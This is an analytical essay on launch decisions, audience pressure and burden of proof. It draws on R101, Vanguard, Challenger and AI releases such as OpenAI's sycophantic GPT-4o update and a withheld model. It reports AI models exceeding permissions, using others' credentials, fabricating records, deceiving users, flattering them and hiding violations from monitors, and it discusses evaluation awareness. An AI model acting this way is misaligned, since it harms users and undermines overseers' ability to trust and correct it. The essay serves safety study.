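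An audience makes both a delay and a failure worse for the director. If it adds 10 to the harm from a delay and 50 to the harm from a failure, the limit rises from 5 per cent to 10 per cent (15 in 150), and the director will accept twice the risk. If it adds 2 to the harm from a delay and 100 to the harm from a failure, the limit falls to 3.5 per cent (7 in 200), and the director becomes more careful. An audience raises the limit if it would mind a delay more, relative to a failure, than the director already does, and lowers it if it would mind a delay less.

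These consequences fall on the director, who may count the embarrassment of a failure and forget the people it hurts. They also come at different times. A rocket that fails usually does so in front of the people who came to see it. A released AI model may do its harm weeks later, after the launch audience has lost interest, but cancelling the launch disappoints that audience the same day. A developer worried mainly about its reputation this week therefore has a stronger reason to go ahead than a rocket team.

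### R101 and the Imperial Conference

R101 was an airship that the British government built to shorten journeys to India and other parts of its empire. It left Cardington on the evening of 4 October 1930, met a storm over northern France and crashed near Beauvais at about two the next morning. The ship caught fire, and 48 of the 54 people on board died. They included Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air, who had wanted to fly to India and back in time to describe his journey to the Imperial Conference, a meeting in London of the empire's governments.

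Davison (2015), in *The R.101 story*, reconstructs the decision from letters, official files and interviews. On 29 August, Thomson and two officials agreed to try to have the R.101 ready by 4 October. He seemed certain that he would be back in London by 20 October. A year earlier, he had said publicly that "no pressure will be brought to bear on the technical staff" to attempt long flights before everything was ready. Davison concludes that Thomson nevertheless put considerable pressure on them. The date therefore influenced him much more than his promise of caution.

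R101 had never flown at full power. Hugh Dowding, who had just taken charge of supply and research at the Air Ministry, wanted the crew to run a full-power test near home at the start of the voyage, so they could turn back if anything went wrong. They apparently never ran it, judging from their radio messages. Reginald Colmore was the director of airship development, and his widow later wrote that he had understood Dowding's request as a suggestion.

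The airship had also never flown in weather as bad as that night's. The afternoon forecast was for winds of 20 to 30 miles an hour over northern France, and one issued after take-off was for 40 to 50 miles an hour at 2,000 feet. Davison assumes that Major Herbert Scott, the senior flying official on board, continued because giving up so soon was unthinkable.

It is harder to say how far the Conference was to blame. At the inquiry, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, one witness felt that the sitting Conference had biased the people who agreed to leave. Another, Squadron Leader Nixon, said Colmore had told him that Thomson decided on the voyage himself but "was not insistent". The historian Peter Masefield, whose letters Davison quotes, put most of the blame on Scott, relying partly on colleagues who remembered that Scott was drinking heavily by then. Masefield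 also believed that Thomson would have supported a delay of 12 hours. If he was right, they could have had the delay by asking Thomson, but they may have assumed he would refuse.

Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, who had been responsible for the airship's engines, thought the Conference played a larger part. He thought the fatal mistake was perhaps insisting on taking the minister to India in style and getting him home in time. He said in 1962 that R101 could almost certainly have reached India if the departure date had been chosen freely. He knew the ship well, but he had an obvious reason to prefer blaming the timetable rather than the machine.

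The court of inquiry, under Sir John Simon, concluded that the immediate cause was a large loss of gas from the front of the R101. The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931) praised the court for reaching this conclusion by elimination and experiment. John Moore-Brabazon, one of Simon's two assessors, was blunter in his own notes, where he listed the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" first under the heading "Blame". He named the departure in bad weather as a consequence and added that the officials had cut short the trials of an airship full of new devices. After the report came out, he wrote to Simon that they had "offended nobody". Because an inquiry also has a public audience, its published findings are a better guide to the technical causes of a failure than to who put pressure on whom.

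*Flight Testing the Titanic* (2015) considers what the airship disaster can teach about managing a research flying programme. This perspective is useful because people on a test flight expect trouble and turn back early, and nobody thinks less of them. The airship was still an experiment, but with a minister on board and a conference waiting in London, turning back would have been a public failure.

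### Vanguard TV-3, a test that became a show

Something similar happened to an American rocket test in 1957, although the people running it hadn't asked for it. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3* describes how John Hagen, the director of the American satellite project Vanguard, briefed President Eisenhower a few days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. No complete Vanguard rocket had flown yet. The first, TV-3 (for "test vehicle"), was due to fly in December to show how the rocket performed. It would carry a four-pound satellite, but Hagen would regard getting it into orbit as "a bonus".

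On 9 October the White House press secretary told reporters, accurately, that the project planned to launch a test vehicle in December. But newspapers reported that an American satellite would be circling the earth by the end of the year. Hagen and his staff felt they had to treat the newspapers' version as an order.

The new schedule forced the team to leave out at least one improvement. The rocket's second stage had never flown, and its lightweight aluminium combustion chamber tended to leak. In factory tests, four such chambers had failed after between 240 and 364 seconds of firing. Engineers found that a tungsten carbide coating helped, and the vehicle chief wanted it on TV-3, but there was no time to add it. The team used an uncoated chamber that had already fired for 50 seconds and needed to last another 150. That total of 200 seconds was only 40 less than the shortest time to failure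 in the tests.

Thousands of people went to Cape Canaveral to watch, and local shops ran out of binoculars. The first attempt came on 4 December. After an 18-hour countdown, the field manager, Dan Mazur, called it off because a valve had frozen, his crew was exhausted and the winds high above the site were marginal. His decision, made in front of reporters from as far away as Europe, shows that a crowd does not make a launch inevitable.

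The second attempt, on 6 December, looks more like a decision under pressure. The rocket was not supposed to lift off in ground winds above 17 miles an hour. Fifty minutes before launch, the wind was 16 miles an hour, with gusts up to 22. Mazur, who could see that the wind was dropping, shrugged at a later report of 15 knots, or just over 17 miles an hour. The rocket rose about four feet, sank back and exploded.

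However, neither the wind nor the missing coating seems to have caused the explosion. The Martin Company, which built the rocket, blamed low pressure in the fuel tank. General Electric, which built the first-stage engine, blamed a loose fuel line and said Martin's workers had been using the lines as ladders. The project's technical director privately thought nobody could determine the cause, but accepted Martin's explanation so work could continue. Both explanations concern the first stage, which had performed very well on a test flight in October. The schedule had certainly led to a compromise in the second stage, but the rocket exploded before that stage could fire.

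Vanguard also failed on launches that drew less attention. According to NASA's *Success-and After*, the next rocket broke up after 57 seconds in February 1958. The one after that put a satellite into orbit in March, and the following four all failed. In all, six of the first seven complete Vanguards failed. American Spacecraft's *Appendix 1* describes the March rocket as identical to the February one, so it is hard to conclude much from a single launch. The day before TV-3 exploded, a Martin vice-president publicly predicted that it would not reach orbit. His reason was that three failures in seven tries were normal for this kind of testing, which is half as many as Vanguard went on to have.

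The crowd and the headlines had a much clearer effect on the consequences of the failure. If the same rocket had exploded in front of a few dozen engineers, they would have called it a bad day of testing. Instead, so many investors tried to sell Martin's shares that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them for an hour and a half, and they ended the day about 6 per cent lower. Soviet diplomats asked their American counterparts whether the United States would like technical aid for backward nations. One Martin engineer struggled to find a painter willing to work on his house.

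General John Medaris, who ran the Army's rival satellite programme, was determined to avoid this, so he did not tell the press his launch date until 24 hours beforehand. His rocket was ready on 29 January 1958, but he held it for two days because of high winds. On 31 January it put America's first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit.

The comparison suggests that secrecy makes it easier to delay a launch, but it cannot show that secrecy leads to better decisions. Medaris had a rocket that had already flown several times, and he had a deadline of his own because the Vanguard team was due to use the launch range on 3 February. Mazur's crew had also stopped for wind, with the whole country watching, and Medaris's second satellite launch failed in March.

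### A vaccine and a missile

The public is sometimes right to be impatient. In April 1955, before a large audience at the University of Michigan, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the American government licensed it the same day. Polio usually spread in summer, so delay would have left children unprotected. But the trial had used specially made vaccine, while the licence also covered batches that several companies were making for general use. Investigators found that one of these companies, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill all the virus in some batches, which paralysed and killed children before officials withdrew its vaccine. The announcement gave good evidence that the vaccine prevented polio, but very little that every manufacturer could make it safely.

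The explosion of a Soviet R-16 missile in 1960 shows that even a very small audience can put pressure on engineers. A team at the Baikonur launch site was secretly preparing the missile's first test flight. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces, sat near the launch pad to hurry the engineers along while they repaired the fully fueled missile. The control system was still unreliable, and an engine started when it should not have. The fire killed Nedelin and dozens of others. A state commission traced it to the control system, and the government kept the accident secret for decades.

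No newspaper had announced that launch, so nobody outside could have been disappointed by a delay. But one superior at the pad can probably put more pressure on an engineer than thousands of spectators on a beach, because he can end the engineer's career. An AI evaluator who reports to the executive waiting for the result can face the same kind of pressure, even if the public has never heard of the model.

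### From Bard to GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-known bad demonstration in AI is Google's presentation of its chatbot Bard in February 2023. Google was in a hurry because OpenAI's ChatGPT had become very popular and Microsoft was adding similar technology to its search engine. In an advertisement, Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell sharply after people noticed. The public could not use Bard yet, so the mistake mostly hurt Google and its shareholders. This is good evidence that a visible error can be expensive, but deciding to demonstrate a system is a much smaller decision than deciding to release it.

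On September 28, 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held off on releasing the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it had permission to do, or for how it told users about its work. CBS News quoted the statement in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive, meaning that it was not always honest with users about its actions.

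Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence makes a model more useful, but a model that never gives up may also try to get around restrictions. The persistence that would have impressed developers at the conference was therefore closely tied to the tendency to exceed its permissions that kept the model from release.

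OpenAI held the model back even though it had a conference full of developers, a keynote by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a stronger product to talk about. A simple theory of audience pressure predicts that it would have released the model, or at least shown it on stage and promised it for later.

Several features of the case made that easier. OpenAI had other models to show. Israel National News reported that it had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that a spokesperson said others would follow soon. This fits McCain's finding about alternative investments, though one company is weak evidence for it. The press accounts also describe the October release as a plan and mention no public promise, so OpenAI may have had no promise to break.

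OpenAI also had an audience outside the conference. The heads of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump on the day of Altman's keynote. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and that Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been very embarrassing that week. In the launch director's calculation, the audience made a failure much more damaging to OpenAI and a delay only slightly more so.

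The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI ignored its audience. The company may have held back the model because of the test results, because a delay would look responsible, or both. The statements quoted in the press contain no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard or whether OpenAI would have been as strict under less public attention. Still, the reasons it gave were specific and unflattering. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have announced a delay without saying that its new model was more deceptive than the old one.

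### The launches nobody investigates

People investigate failures more than successes, so a collection of cases like R101 and TV-3 will make audiences look dangerous. If R101 had arrived safely with the minister on board, there would have been no court of inquiry. Millions of people have watched successful rocket launches, and technology companies regularly announce products in advance that then work. If eight out of ten launches have a large audience and the audience makes no difference, about eight out of ten failures will have one too.

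Decisions to hold are even harder to find. Mazur's cancellation on 4 December is remembered mainly because the rocket exploded two days later. AI companies have presumably held back models that the public never heard of, and a fair comparison would include them.

A proper study would start by listing all launch decisions for similar systems over some period, including decisions to hold. Researchers would record what each team knew at the time, and someone who did not know the outcome would judge how ready the system was. They could then compare systems that had a public launch date with equally ready systems that had none. They would also have to account for how organisations choose what to publicise. If a company announces only the products it is sure of, deciding in front of an audience would look safer than it is. It would look riskier than it is if a government publicises its most ambitious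 projects.

Counting accidents would take too long to show whether public dates make launches riskier. Even if a public date raised the chance of failure from 10 to 15 per cent, researchers would need nearly 700 launches with a public date and as many without to have a good chance of detecting the effect. It would be more practical to count how often teams went ahead with a known problem unresolved, because this happens more often than accidents do and is closer to what an audience might influence. An AI developer could do this with its own records. It could also randomly choose which release dates to announce early and which to keep private until the review is over. A developer that wanted to be safe without waiting for the results could always make the decision before announcing a date.

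An audience should make people more careful if it minds a failure much more than a delay, as OpenAI's audience probably did in September 2026. It also helps if the audience knows beforehand that a hold is normal. Vanguard's officials spent the last few days before the launch explaining that the launch was only a test, but by then the newspapers had been promising a satellite for two months. People may also be more careful when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they can't guess.

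Even then, an audience mostly encourages companies to guard against the failures it would notice. After Bard's error, any company would check the facts in its advertisements. A customer watching a demonstration can spot a wrong answer about a telescope, but cannot tell that a model would exceed its permissions once in a thousand long tasks.

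## Who must prove what when evidence is scarce

A model that exceeds its permissions once in a thousand long tasks can pass a demonstration and may also pass the developer's tests. The person deciding whether to release it then has no proof that it is either dangerous or safe. The decision depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An inconclusive test leads to "go" if the burden is on the people who want to stop the launch, and to "hold" or "proceed with limits" if it is on the people who want to launch.

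Criminal courts have an explicit rule that the defendant goes free if the prosecution's evidence is inconclusive. Launch teams often have no written rule for inconclusive evidence, and the burden of proof then tends to fall on whoever objects to the launch.

OpenAI has a rule of this kind for monitoring models in training and testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even though nobody has shown that the model did anything wrong. The time limit matters as much as the default to pause, because without it staff could keep investigating while the model kept running.

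### What a clean test result can show

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and testers try *n* conversations chosen at random from those that real users will have, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

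After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Over a billion conversations, a rate of 0.03 per cent would mean 300,000 failures, but the same test result is also consistent with zero.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 trials reveal at least one failure | Expected failures in a billion conversations |
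|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

Testing is very good at finding common failures and poor at finding rare ones. That hardly matters when the failure is an error in a recipe, but when it is detailed help with a weapon or a break-in at another company, even a rate of one in a million may be too high.

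Suppose a developer will tolerate a certain failure in at most one conversation in a million, and it runs 10,000 trials without a failure. Showing that the model meets this standard would take three million such trials, so the developer is nowhere near proving it. But a colleague who wants to delay the release can't point to a single failure either. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on which side has to prove its case, and hardly at all on the test results.

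More testing would help, but it takes time. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need 250,000 hours to check three million conversations, or about 125 years of full-time work. Developers can have other models do the checking much faster, but then they need to know how often those models miss a problem.

### Why real tests show less

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, resemble real use, and test the same model that the developer will release. Tests usually fall short of each of these conditions, so 3/*n* is optimistic.

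Testers have to guess what users will do. If 1 per cent of real conversations run to hundreds of messages and the test set contains only short ones, a clean result doesn't show how the system will behave in 10 million of every billion conversations. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, because red-teamers deliberately write hostile prompts and so may find failures much more often than ordinary users would.

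Failures also come in clusters. Testers commonly produce a large test set by rewording a small number of situations. Suppose they write 100 versions of each of 100 situations. If the model treats all versions of a situation alike, the 10,000 trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent rather than 0.03 per cent. At 3 per cent, a billion conversations could include up to 30 million failures.

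A third difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what many people fear, which is that a model will behave well when it notices a test and badly afterwards.

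The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. The rate was only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

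The researchers cautioned that their matching of test cases to real ones was approximate and that six models were a small sample. Even so, the study means that neither a developer who has to prove safety nor a critic who has to prove danger can rely fully on test scores. More realistic tests help only for a while because, according to OpenAI as reported by Infobae, each generation of models detects flaws in the tests that the previous one missed.

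OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. In an audit, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records without telling the user. An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. If it finds nothing, the auditors may only have looked in the wrong places. Audits are therefore more useful to someone who has to prove danger than to someone who has to prove safety.

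The last assumption fails when engineers change a model after testing it, because a clean result strictly applies only to the version tested. A team that makes a small change two days before the release can repeat all the tests or argue that the change doesn't matter. The deadline makes the second option very tempting.

### The Challenger teleconference

The night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove that a launch was safe. The company built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was made of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them to keep hot gas from escaping.

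Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters from a January 1985 flight. He writes in *Pre-Disaster Background* that hot gas had blown past the first seal in two joints and left long stretches of blackened grease between the first seal and the second. The launch was the coldest so far, with the joints at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). That summer he sent a memo about the danger to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, according to the Online Ethics Center.

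On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA officials against launching below 53 degrees. They argued that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly and that nobody had experience of flying in such cold. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported them.

NASA's officials disputed the evidence. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center, pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees, so the link with temperature was unproven. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, and asked whether it expected NASA to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.

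Thiokol then asked for a few minutes to talk privately. General manager Jerry Mason, whom Boisjoly later described as pressing for the launch, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The senior managers decided without the engineers to approve the launch, and Kilminster returned to the teleconference and read out the new recommendation. The next morning, a joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing the crew of seven.

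Boisjoly and Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that night. In an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were fit to fly. This time the engineers felt they had to prove beyond doubt that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. NASA treated a second contractor similarly. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that launching with ice on the pad was safe. If the people who want to launch have to prove safety, a statement like that is enough to stop them.

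Mulloy's defenders can reply that NASA always questioned its contractors hard, whichever way they argued, and that his objection about the 75-degree flight was fair. The reversed burden of proof also doesn't fully explain the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

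### What could the engineers have shown?

Statisticians later asked how strong the evidence had been. NASA had data on the seals from 23 earlier launches. All four launches with joints at 63 degrees or colder had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 250. This slightly overstates the case because the 63-degree cutoff was chosen after the damage was known, but the evidence that cold mattered is still strong.

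The risk that cold would destroy a shuttle was harder to estimate. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to the earlier launches. They estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees, the temperature at launch, and about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60 degrees. A launch director who accepted a risk of up to 5 per cent would therefore have postponed the launch on 28 January and gone ahead at 60 degrees. However, the 13 per cent estimate relies on extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and the researchers already knew which component had failed.

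Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. Their charts did not plot O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. He thought that graph would have made the danger obvious to everyone in the meeting.

Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers could not have drawn the graph Tufte wanted, because they did not have the temperatures for all the flights. They also said that Tufte's graph mixed air temperatures with seal temperatures and showed the wrong kind of damage. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he also knew better than Tufte what information he had that night. His side seems to be right about the missing data. Tufte is still right that including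 the undamaged flights makes the pattern much clearer.

Their dispute matters only because the engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous. Under the ordinary rule, they would have needed neither the graph nor the missing temperatures. They could have said that no shuttle had flown below 53 degrees and that the seals had leaked badly at 53. NASA would then have had to show why 31 degrees was acceptable, which nobody at the meeting could have done.

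### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI faced a similar choice over an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The update had measured well, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had held back *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement. The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

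Before the release, the standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test*, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

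OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It chose to launch, and the rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

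OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call". In hindsight, the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked. Users tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would do well in such a test, perhaps better than an honest one. The testers' unease was vague, but they were more likely to feel it if something was wrong than if nothing was.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and users like the faulty updates as much as the sound ones. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 36 per cent chance of a fault, even if none of them can say what is wrong.

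OpenAI had in effect been using two burdens of proof. The model had to pass safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, before it could launch. Tests for hallucination and deception mostly served to track progress, so stopping a launch over those problems required somebody to make a convincing case against the model. After the rollback, the company changed this by committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to accept testers' impressions as grounds for doing so. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an extra trial phase with volunteers.

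The new rule would have made it easier to stop the April update, but it can also hold back sound ones. With the invented figures above, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would hold back 14 updates in every 100, nine of them sound, and would still let half of the faulty ones through. OpenAI promised to weigh such impressions, so it can still overrule them, and the promise does not specify how much unease is enough to block an update.

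### Claude Opus 4 and the opposite default

A month later Anthropic released a model under the opposite rule. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of protection called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

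Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some relevant tests, and some outside red-teamers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer evaluators need to determine which side it is on. They had not finished when the model launched.

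Under Anthropic's policy, the stricter ASL-3 protections applied unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had been able to determine this for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with the protections in May 2025 and kept evaluating it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company could remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

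This default gave Anthropic a good reason to finish the evaluation, since a clear answer might free it from the burden of extra safeguards, which was real but bearable. The company trained separate models to watch conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous answers, initially only about biological weapons. These models used some additional computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. It had started this work before it needed to, partly to get practice.

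The decision probably went so smoothly because Anthropic had safeguards ready and did not have to choose between an unprotected release and no release. If the safeguards had been six months from completion, the same default would have required it to hold back its best model for six months because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated. The Opus 4 release is good evidence that a precautionary default can work when the precautions are ready, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without them.

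Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next set of protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if that is a fair reply about the promise, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that the model fell below an unpublished threshold.

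The rule for the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts the burden of proof on the company once a model has reached that threshold, but its wording does not settle who must show that the model has reached it. OpenAI resolved that doubt cautiously for Astra in August 2026.

### Should the burden fall on those who want to launch?

The general argument that it should has four premises.

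1. Before the launch of a powerful, unproven system, the tests that a team has time for will often be unable to establish either safety or danger.
2. When that happens, the side that bears the burden of proof loses.
3. A mistaken launch usually does more harm than a mistaken hold.
4. The developer can produce evidence about the system more cheaply than the people who object to the launch.

If the side that bears the burden of proof will often lose, it seems better to choose the rule whose mistakes do less harm, and to ask for evidence from whoever can most easily supply it. Both considerations put the burden on the people who want to launch the system.

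The first premise follows from the rule of three for rare failures, but it is false for common ones, which a week of testing will usually reveal. The second premise is true by definition.

People who reject the argument mostly reject the third premise. They can point out that a hold also does harm, as it would have with the polio vaccine, and that this harm is easy to overlook because its victims never learn what they missed. This is a good reason not to apply the premise to every product, but it is less persuasive for a system that can break into other companies' computers, where a mistake hurts people who had no say in the launch. Even so, those who rely on the premise have to defend it case by case, with an estimate of the harm the delay would do.

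In an organisation, people disagree about the chance of failure, and those who most want to launch often produce the estimate. NASA's safety office, for instance, got its 99 per cent figure for the foam ramp by leaving out known losses. A burden of proof protects the decision against estimates like that. A more theoretical objection is that a rational decision-maker needs no burden of proof, because she can estimate the chance of failure, compare the harms and choose. That is correct for one honest person with a settled estimate.

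The fourth premise seems the strongest for AI. A developer has the model, the records of its use and the staff to run tests, while an outside critic may have only the finished product. Employees can also lack data, as Thiokol's engineers did. The burden of proof also affects the developer's incentives. If critics have to prove danger, a developer gains nothing by building a test that might reveal it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. Having to prove safety gives the developer a reason to improve its tests and safeguards, because, as *Safety Cases Explained* argues, they make its case more convincing.

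The usual objection to the conclusion is that nobody can prove a system safe. No number of clean trials brings the upper bound on the risk of failure down to zero, so a rule that required proof of safety would permanently ban aeroplanes as well as AI systems.

Defenders reply that the burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof. A safety case only has to show that a system is "safe enough" (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024) or "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The engineer writing it has to state the system's use, the acceptable risk and the confidence that the evidence supports. None of these has to be perfect, and a reader can dispute each one separately.

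A safety case can also combine several kinds of evidence, rather than relying on clean trials alone. Suppose a model completes 10,000 representative tasks without breaking its limits, so its failure rate is probably no more than 0.03 per cent. Engineers also stage 300 violations, and a monitor catches all of them, so it probably misses no more than 1 per cent. If the two kinds of failure are independent, at most 0.0003 per cent of tasks would contain a violation that the monitor misses. In a billion tasks, that is at most 3,000 uncaught violations, compared with 300,000 if there were no monitor. Testing the model alone would take a million clean trials to establish the same limit. Each of the two original bounds holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

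The assumption of independence is the weak point. If a model hides the violations it is inclined to commit, the monitor will miss far more than 1 per cent of them, and the staged violations will not reveal this. OpenAI therefore measures *monitorability*, or how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not.

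The reply to the objection therefore succeeds in showing that developers can meet a burden of proof in principle. But for very rare and very large harms, they may not yet have evidence that a sceptic would accept, and an honest safety case would then end in a hold.

### How far AI falls short of aviation and nuclear power

Feakins and colleagues write that the British nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce safety cases, in 1965. An engineer writing one for a reactor can draw on well-understood physics, failure rates for pumps and valves, and decades of operation. The behaviour of a new AI model is much harder to predict from its parts, and its predecessor may have been in use for only a few months.

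In its training guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI attributed this gap to the complexity of new models and treated safety cases as a goal to work towards. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in the guidelines to review training data, to keep tamper-proof records of what models do, and to stop work when a model's recognition that it is being tested reaches a set level. OpenAI also describes an alarm that would automatically pause a training run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

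OpenAI put no number on the shortfall, which would be hard to measure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was that the guidelines list specific risks and so omit any that their authors did not think of. He also wanted developers to count a model's attempt to break its limits as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Attempts should be more common than successes, so counting them would give developers more data and alert them to the danger sooner.

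He also quoted a blunter complaint from Sean Heelan, who thought OpenAI had the default backwards. Heelan thought the company assumed that its training had to go ahead and that it would try to minimize incidents, when it should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. No developer could guarantee that, for the same reason that nobody can prove a model safe. But OpenAI could state how likely such interference is and what evidence it has, and critics could then argue about whether the risk is acceptable.

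David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports before he left, compared the company unfavourably with the same industries. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his article in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI goes from one launch to the next without the care he believes is needed, and that it lacks the layers of redundancy that keep an ordinary human error at a power plant from becoming a disaster. His opinion of the documents OpenAI offers as evidence is somewhat credible because he knew them better than almost anyone, but a summary of his article is weak evidence about particular launches.

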